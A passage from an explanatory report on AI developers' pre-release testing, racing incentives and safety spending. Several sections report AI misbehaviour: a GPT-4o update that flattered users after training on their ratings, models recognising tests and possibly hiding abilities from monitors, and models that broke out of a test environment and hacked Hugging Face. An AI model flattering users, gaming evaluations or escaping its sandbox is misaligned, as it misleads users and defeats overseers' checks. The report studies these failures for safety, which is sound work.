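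Some reporting has become worse. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but only vague remarks for its most recent release. Environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, even though several developers had shown they could do it. One interviewee explained that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". The overall trend in bias reporting is less clear. The average score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study, but that quarter included only 11 models.

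Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on trust, inequality, employment and the concentration of power from their survey, because these depend on how people use a model. The survey's low scores therefore cover only developers' reporting on the effects that are easiest to assess before release.

### Jobs and the economy

Developers publish most of their work on employment after release. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and three days later researchers from the company and the University of Pennsylvania posted *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). They estimated that about 80 percent of American workers could do at least a tenth of their tasks in half the time or less with a language model or software built on one. They did not try to predict whether employers would then hire fewer people.

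Anthropic's Economic Index, started in February 2025, matches real conversations with the company's Claude models to a US government list of job tasks. In the first report, Claude helped people with a task in 57 percent of the use and did the task for them in 43 percent. Anthropic could not have collected this data before anyone used the models.

Developers can run one kind of economic test before release. For its GDPval benchmark (2025), OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared a model's results with a human's, without knowing which was which. The benchmark evaluates capability, so it doesn't predict how many people firms will employ after a model is released.

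### A forecast about racing

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tried to predict an effect the release could have on the whole industry. According to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the company was worried about "acceleration risk", the risk that a release could set off a race in which developers lower their safety standards and powerful AI arrives sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

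OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the release, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the release by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would announcing it more quietly than GPT-3. But OpenAI said it had learned from recent releases that keeping quiet achieves little when a model can do something new that anyone can try.

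A second study looked at relations between countries. It concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect them by increasing demand for rival products abroad.

This forecasting exercise was an attempt to model a cascading effect, and it dealt with choices that OpenAI controlled. Outsiders learned little from it because the card omits the forecasters' probabilities and the date from which they counted the six months, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI followed their advice. OpenAI called the method experimental. The subject appears again in a 2026 risk report by Anthropic, which has a section on "acceleration dynamics".

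### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began distributing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that had effects the company had not foreseen. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained how this had happened in two unusually frank posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

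OpenAI had run several kinds of test before the launch. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as general helpfulness. Safety tests checked for dangerous answers, including answers to questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it behaved. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who still had the old version.

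None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery. The company had discussed the problem for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Some staff who tried the model said it felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none of them named flattery as the problem.

OpenAI had good scores and positive reactions from users, but also a vague unease about the model. It launched because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Within days, the model's behaviour was clearly a problem. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

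The cause of the flattery made the A/B test a poor check. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the signal that kept flattery under control. People often like flattery, so a company that trains a model partly to win users' approval, and then tests it by asking whether they approve, may record its mistake as a success. A scenario would have helped even without numbers, because somebody would have had to ask how a more agreeable model would affect a person who was angry or unwell.

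OpenAI then promised to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some users volunteer to try early versions. In August 2025, the company reported "substantial improvements" in sycophancy with GPT-5, by its own assessment.

### Testing whole conversations

Like flattery, some kinds of misuse do their harm over many messages. On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published a paper on the weaknesses of safety tests, including those that consist of a single prompt. Its researchers describe a user who wants help with a romance scam and presents it, step by step, as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Business Standard reports that each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people.

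Anthropic recommends letting one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model answers, so that no two conversations are the same. The tested model fails a conversation if any of its answers is inappropriate. A model that gave an inappropriate answer 2 percent of the time, independently of what came before, would pass 98 percent of single-prompt tests but fail about a third of conversations with 20 answers. Real users who mean harm adapt their questions, so the true failure rate could be higher.

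In the paper, Anthropic also criticises safety tests that count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on such a test but leave a person in crisis without help. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic counts such a refusal as a failure in its own right. The company therefore wants developers to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it helps with harmful ones.

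Long conversations produce more text than people can read, so developers use other AI models as judges. These judges can favour long answers and models from their own developer, and may pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. Anthropic recommends checking the judges against human experts and publishing the statistical uncertainty in the results, so that readers can tell a real improvement from chance.

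All of this has some precedent. Anthropic's February card for Opus 4.6 already had a section on longer conversations. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute developed similar tests with police and policy experts. *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, by Mai, Gausen and colleagues, covers romance scams, identity theft and impersonation of chief executives.

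Better test conversations don't help if the model recognises that it is being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic admits in a 2026 risk report that its models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, perhaps more often than its researchers can detect. A model could also deliberately hide an ability. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for signs of this. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi objects that this check relies partly on the tested model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning, which a more capable model might not do.

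### Restricting Mythos Preview and Astra

In cybersecurity, developers have used a prediction about society to decide who gets a model. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a fairly short chain of predicted effects. If anyone could use the model, attackers would find unknown flaws with it, and some would exploit them before the owners had repaired them. Defenders who got the model first could repair many flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

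Anthropic accordingly chose partners whose products protect or run many other systems, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model (Quartz, 2026) and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. It therefore offered far more for running the model, which is mainly how partners find flaws, than for the volunteers who would have to fix many of them, and the backlog formed at the repair stage.

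Anthropic also planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering abilities like those of Mythos Preview to everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who did not have access, thought the risk was credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. The delay was probably expensive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes it in a list of costly decisions made for safety, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

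OpenAI reached a similar result in a different way. In a post of August 2026, it said it could not yet rule out that GPT-6 Astra meets its framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. According to the post, a model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal.

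Once Astra had met the threshold, OpenAI needed stronger safeguards. It decided to give the full model to organisations that protect important infrastructure, including the US government, and to give other users a version that refuses advanced attacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI was concerned about people misusing the model and about the model taking unauthorised actions itself. Choosing users carefully helps against misuse but does little about a model that breaks its limits while working for a trusted customer.

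OpenAI also has a commercial interest here. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue, and that it declined to name the organisations with full access. Organisations chosen to protect the public might largely be the company's best customers, and outsiders can't check this without the names.

For users without special access, protection depends on the model refusing forbidden requests. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that in tests where people tried to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. About one request in twelve still succeeded, and an attacker can try again. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work. The restrictions could therefore make it harder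 for a small company without special access to check its own software.

### Effects that appear only in use

Developers can reasonably reply to complaints about what they leave out that nobody can observe some effects until people use a model. Reuel and colleagues accept a version of this argument, since they did not expect developers to assess society-wide effects at this stage. A developer doesn't know which businesses will build on its model or what people will start asking it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before, so a test written a year earlier might well have left such advice out.

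But use does not reveal an effect unless somebody looks for it. The A/B test of GPT-4o observed real users, and it gave a misleading result because it recorded what they liked in the short term. To learn about dependence, a developer has to plan in advance to ask users about something other than their satisfaction.

Waiting until after release to examine effects also does more harm for some effects than for others. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, but it couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Withdrawing GPT-4 could not have undone a race between companies, because rivals would already have seen what was possible.

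A limited release can provide some of the evidence earlier. For instance, the backlog of unrepaired flaws appeared while only Anthropic and about 50 partners had Mythos Preview. But a release to security teams can't show effects that depend on large numbers of users, such as those on the wages of junior programmers or on teenagers who use chatbots for company.

A developer can still write down before release what it expects those effects to be and what would prove it wrong. The forecasters of 2023 used concrete signs of acceleration, so anyone could have checked their probabilities a year later if OpenAI had published them.

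## Incentives to release quickly and incentives to test

A developer earns nothing from a finished model while still testing it. Testing may prevent harm, but much of that harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Economists call such harm an externality. Developers have less reason to prevent harm they won't pay for, and competition can weaken that reason further.

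### How long a firm without rivals would test

Imagine a firm with no competitors that has to decide how many weeks, T, to test a new model. Each week of delay costs it an amount c. If it released the model untested, there would be a probability p of harm of size H. Testing lowers that probability at a steady rate r. The firm would pay a share k of any harm, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers. It therefore chooses T to minimise:

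cT + k·H·p·exp(−rT)

The first part is the cost of delay, which grows by the same amount every week. The second is the harm that the firm expects to pay for, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The firm should stop when another week would cost as much as it saves, which happens when c = r·k·H·p·exp(−rT). Solving for T gives:

T = (1/r)·ln(k·r·p·H/c)

If the result is negative, the firm does best to release the model at once.

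Suppose, with invented values, that delay costs $50 million a week, the possible harm is $20 billion and its initial probability is 5 percent. Let r be 0.2, so that each week of testing removes about 18 percent of the remaining risk. If a firm would pay for all the harm, it tests for about 7 weeks and cuts the probability to 1.25 percent. If it would pay for only 30 percent of the harm, it tests for less than one week, and the probability stays above 4 percent. The total expected harm is then about $830 million instead of $250 million. If the firm would pay for less than a quarter of the harm, it doesn't test at all.

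The speed of testing also matters. If r doubles to 0.4, the firm that pays for all the harm finishes testing sooner, after about 5 weeks, while the firm that pays for 30 percent of it now tests for about 2 weeks. Both end up with half the risk they had before. If r falls below 0.05, even the firm that pays for all the harm skips testing, because a week of testing no longer prevents enough harm to justify the delay.

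Anthropic (2026) describes a similar problem with slow tests in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, largely because more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

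A developer can spend money to make testing faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on races between two players, uses the same kind of exponential curve for learning about safety. It keeps the speed of learning fixed but sketches an extension in which investment raises that speed, with diminishing returns.

The one-firm model leaves a lot out. Testing lowers the risk only if the firm acts on what it finds, by repairing the AI model, restricting it or withholding it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) explains that such tests estimate only the least that a model can do, so a test that finds nothing may give false comfort. The firm also may not receive all the benefits of a release, just as it may not bear all the harm. If a new model would help hospitals or network defenders far more than it earns for its developer, the firm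 could test for longer than is best for society.

The weekly cost of delay is also not really constant. It depends on what other developers are doing.

### When several developers race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

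A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ represents how much the race depends on capability. The larger μ is, the less a team gains by cutting precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all of them have chosen the same s and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, which is the probability that its best rival was ahead by less than ε. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s·e, so the team expects to gain ε·s·e/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the probability of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. In a Nash equilibrium,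 where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain and the cost are equal. This gives s·e/μ = 1/n, and so:

s = min(1, μ/(n·e))

With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams take full precautions. Three teams choose a safety level of about 0.67, and five choose 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. With ten teams, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless, but a small advantage is still worth as much to it.

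Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to invented values, with e at 0.5 throughout.

| Teams | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% chance of disaster | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
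| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but in the last two rows the risk falls from 3 to 1 percent with more teams when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts precautions if the second team is close behind, which is more likely with more teams.

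These results depend on strong assumptions: the first team to finish takes the whole prize, only its precautions matter, and each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. In reality, several developers sell competing AI models at the same time, and testing can improve a product. So the model helps to explain the direction in which the number of teams, their enmity and their knowledge affect the outcome, but its percentages don't apply to any real company.

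Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a version with two rival states. If their levels of performance are a and b, the first state wins with probability:

exp(m·a) / (exp(m·a) + exp(m·b))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1 and 99 percent of the time if m is 50. States generally take more risks as m rises, because cutting precautions is more likely to win them the race. Publishing capabilities is less dangerous in this model than in the earlier one. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, it increases the risk only when m is above about 6. At lower values, luck matters more and public information is safer, because states that discover they are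 far apart compete less.

They also tried a version in which the loser's precautions affect the risk, as would happen if every developer's models could cause harm. This made the race more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless teams bear the risk themselves. They skip precautions and develop faster, but they may lose everything they have gained, a risk that careful teams don't face. Developers are in a similar position when they first use a new model internally. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was meant to protect the company's own systems, so the company itself would have been harmed if the review had failed.

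### Whether rivals would slow down by themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Knowledge about safety advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds that knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

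In the simplest case, the yearly risk is a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth rate. If λ is smaller than that, the firms race, and an agreement to keep pace would collapse because either firm would gain by breaking it. If λ is larger than (1 − g)α, racing can't last, since the leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival didn't. In between, the firms might race or keep pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

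Suppose, again with invented values, that α is 0.4, β is 0.2 and g is 0.5. The two limits are then 0.1 and 0.2. Firms that could add 10 percentage points to their yearly growth by racing would accept nearly a 10 percent chance of disaster every year. They would accept this much risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted some of society's losses would find it easier to slow down.

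Faster progress on safety makes restraint more likely. If g rises to 0.8, the limits fall to 0.04 and 0.08. At a yearly risk of 0.09, firms that would have raced before would then find it profitable to keep pace with safety. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may hold back safety research, because researchers have less time to study AI systems at each level of capability before the next arrives, and competition draws people and AI labour into building capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this effect because it holds g fixed.

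Secrecy is another obstacle, since developers use new models internally before outsiders see them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. With the values above, a yearly risk of 0.15 and a discount rate of 30 percent, their formula implies that restraint would survive if progress stayed hidden for no more than about three years. If everything else happened ten times as fast, the limit would be under four months.

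Models of competing states also allow for restraint. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is well behind avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

### What a week of delay costs

Outsiders don't know how much a week of delay costs a developer, but the sums at stake are large. Anthropic has raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. California companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Investors who pay such prices presumably expect sales to keep growing fast.

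If a month's delay lowered a $965 billion valuation by 1 percent, it would cost about $2.2 billion a week. At that cost, the firm in the one-firm model would not test at all, even if it had to pay for all the harm. But a high valuation also gives a developer more to lose from a scandal. One that lowered the same valuation by 10 percent would cost the developer's owners almost $100 billion. The pressure could therefore be strong either to release quickly or to test, but these calculations are not evidence that any developer has rushed a particular release.

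Leads over competitors can be short. Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra, for example, both came out in September 2026. When releases are this close together, a developer that spends seven more weeks on testing may launch a model that a rival has already overtaken.

There is some direct evidence that deadlines affect test quality. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

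Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, also give a safety reason for releasing models. They have written that the future is safer if many people have access to powerful AI, because society can then build up defences. They compare this with making cars safer through better roads and seat belt laws. If they are right, delaying a release carries its own safety risk. But the argument suits OpenAI's commercial interests, because the company earns money from wide use, and the maintainers who received thousands of reports of software flaws had little time to build up defences.

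### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition has visibly affected the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep the risks of its models acceptably low. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote made an exception, at first only for an "extreme emergency". A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

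Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. In an argument similar to the race models, Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

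The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. But some stronger measures, such as security that would stop most state-backed thieves from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release, but only if it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. A model is highly capable if, for instance, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would then delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had "a significant lead" over its competitors.

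In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may also wait for its rival to catch up, after which both firms keep pace with safety. Anthropic's policy allows for this in principle, because the company commits to following its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It admits that it often won't have enough information to know, which is another result of secrecy between developers.

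OpenAI added a similar exception when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, while still keeping its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

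The third condition is weaker than it looks, because a developer that compares its own contribution with the risk its rivals already create may honestly conclude that it adds little. If five developers reason this way, the total risk can rise a lot even though none of them thinks it has made much difference. Anthropic requires its board and an oversight trust to approve decisions that rely heavily on this kind of argument.

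Conditional promises can also encourage restraint. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain a safe pace if each slows down as long as the other does and races forever once the other breaks the agreement. The threat works only if both firms prefer the safe pace to racing and can detect cheating. *The IAEA Solution* describes another bargain, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous technology in return.

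Williams and Freund, who write on AI governance, disliked Anthropic's change at first. They worried that it made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also noted that the old policy gave a company a reason not to declare its model dangerous, because it would then have to add costly safeguards or stop work. In the one-firm model, a bad test result could therefore harm the firm far more than the weeks spent on testing.

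They think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals, for example by committing a minimum level of staff or investment to its safety goals. Such a promise would directly affect how the company divides its effort, and outsiders could check it more easily than a promise to act once risk becomes unacceptable. But Anthropic can do more than its policy requires, as it did when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

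### What pushes developers to test

Liability makes a developer pay for a larger share of the harm it causes. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of developing and testing models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. No court has confirmed these allegations.

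The suit concerns harm done during testing, before any release. If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to build secure test environments, but they may also run fewer tests of dangerous abilities. Before California sued, OpenAI said that it was strengthening its safeguards and investing significantly more in stopping misbehaviour by its models. But the state was already investigating in September, so it's hard to know how much the legal threat contributed.

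Liability is limited because no company can pay more than it is worth. A firm valued at $965 billion could pay for the $20 billion harm in the one-firm model, but for less than a fifth of a $5 trillion catastrophe. Firms therefore bear a smaller share of larger harms, so liability is weakest for the disasters that safety frameworks mainly address.

Insurance could encourage testing if insurers charged more for poorly tested models. A developer would then pay for some of the expected harm in advance, and could save money by testing more. This argument is theoretical. To set a fair premium, an insurer needs to know how likely a loss is. The underwriters who estimated the damage from a radioactive bomb in Atlanta did not have to estimate how likely such a bombing was.

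Business customers give developers a reason to test for faults that would hurt those customers. A bank has little use for an agent that sends money to the wrong account, even if it writes code well. Pressure from such customers may partly explain why OpenAI trains its models to resist malicious instructions, but the public documents don't separate commercial motives from concern about safety.

Even demanding customers pay mainly for their own protection. A company that buys a tool for finding software flaws wants the tool to be accurate, but it loses nothing when unpaid maintainers elsewhere can't keep up with reports of flaws. In the one-firm model, k is therefore close to 1 for faults that drive away paying customers and close to 0 for harm to strangers. This would help explain why developers carefully test whether their models follow instructions but rarely examine effects on employment,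 though it doesn't prove that money is the reason.

There is better evidence that reputation matters, at least after something has gone wrong, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But users had liked that version in tests, so customer pressure can also favour a harmful model until the harm becomes obvious.

Developers also influence one another. Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies have introduced filters against biological weapons much like its own. But Anthropic is judging its own influence here. Public concern and government pressure would have pushed companies in the same direction, and several later frameworks followed promises made at the Seoul summit.

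Anthropic also credits the policy with changing its priorities. The company made faster progress on the filters that block dangerous questions and answers because staff had to treat certain safeguards as launch requirements. In version 3.0, it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund consider this a valuable addition. The promise reverses the usual effect of competition, since a rival's better safeguards would lead Anthropic to improve its own.

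Employees can put pressure on a developer. Under version 3.4, at least 200 of Anthropic's staff see the complete risk reports, and anyone can report a suspected breach anonymously. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. These arrangements let staff object, but they don't show how often objections change decisions. OpenAI, for example, launched the GPT-4o update even though some of its staff were uneasy about it.

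## How developers divide people, money, compute and time

Williams and Freund want developers to guarantee a minimum level of staff or investment for safety. Checking such a guarantee would require accounts that list safety separately, and developers publish very little of this information. Outsiders can find out roughly what the largest developers spend and, less precisely, how much of that goes to research. Anthropic has released figures for the share that goes to safety, covering one week.

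### Money

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, has broken down the spending of three developers. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch relied on projections that the news site The Information reported in December 2025.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
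|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for running models for users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | Included under staff | 27% | 15% |

Epoch calls its figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative, and its estimate of total costs now looks low. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* relays a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft prospectus for a share sale. It gives revenue of about $4.6 billion for 2025 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, which implies costs of nearly $12.7 billion. Part of the gap may be because Epoch started from a projected loss that left out depreciation.

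Safety is not one of the categories. The salary of someone who tests models for hacking ability counts as a staff cost, and the chips they use presumably count as research compute, along with the chips that train the next model.

According to Anthropic's public prospectus from October 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. In the draft, it also gave no figure for safety research, but it warned investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers,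 and that its returns are unclear.

Money seems to be the least scarce of those three. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. Compute is scarcer, since Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. In the first half of 2026, it took in almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. If the chips that run a safety test could have served customers instead, the test may cost the company several times what its accounts show. The $7 is an average, and the next dollar spent might bring in much less, but the company still has a reason to ration tests even though it has plenty of cash.

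Company accounts don't record delays as safety spending. Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The sales a company loses through such a delay could easily exceed the salaries of everyone who works on its safety tests.

### Compute

Before the final training run that produces a released model, a developer tries out ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate what share of a developer's R&D compute spending goes to final runs. For OpenAI it was 9.6 percent of about $5 billion in 2024. For Z.ai it was 12.3 percent of $216 million and for MiniMax 22.6 percent of $141 million, in both cases over twelve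 months ending in 2025.

The Chinese companies disclosed their total research compute, but Denain and Wu had to work out the cost of the final runs. They started from the number of calculations each run needed, in floating-point operations (FLOP), and converted it into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume chips that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. On these chips, a hypothetical training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $22 million at 25 percent of top speed and $2 per chip per hour. It would cost $12 million at 35 percent and $1.50, and $56 million at 15 percent and $3. Denain and Wu consider all the values in these ranges plausible for ordinary training, so they drew 50,000 random combinations and reported the middle of the results.

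MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one family of video models, Hailuo. A single Hailuo model could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, close to the other two.

Most of the activities that Denain and Wu include in the remaining 77 to 90 percent, such as experiments at different scales and producing artificial data, help to make models more capable, so that share doesn't measure caution. Safety tests presumably belong there too, but the estimate doesn't list them separately. The estimate also measures spending, not calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so a dollar spent on research buys less computing.

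Epoch's other estimates divide compute only between research and serving users. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025 and used a larger share for research in 2024. Research here includes both training runs and hacking tests.

Anthropic's figures for one week in July 2026 are therefore unusual. The Indian Express reports that safety received 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development, and 12 percent of the compute for "AI-driven" research and development. The shares may differ because the wider total includes large training runs, which use an enormous amount of compute without much help from AI researchers. If so, safety's share of the wider total would fall in any week when Anthropic trains a big model, even if the safety teams did as much work as before.

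Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If two-thirds of that went on research and internal use, as in the first half of the year, safety's 6 percent share came to roughly $30 million a week, and other research received almost 16 times as much.

The figures cover a single week chosen by the company, which also decided what counted as safety. They don't separate tests of a finished model from other work, such as research on training methods that make models more honest. They are also a poor measure of work that needs little compute. For example, nine experts spent weeks on estimates for Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, but their work would have added very little to a developer's chip use, even if the developer had employed them all.

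### The promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed share of compute. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), it announced a new team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wanted the team to solve the main technical problems within four years, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

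The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team had never received anything close to 20 percent.

They said OpenAI allocated its compute through a budget it reviewed every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews. Managers routinely turned down the team's requests, although its total use was far below what OpenAI had promised. The shortage stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, but the team did publish one paper, in December 2023, on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

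Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike had already said publicly that his team was "struggling for compute", which supports the story but not any particular number. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

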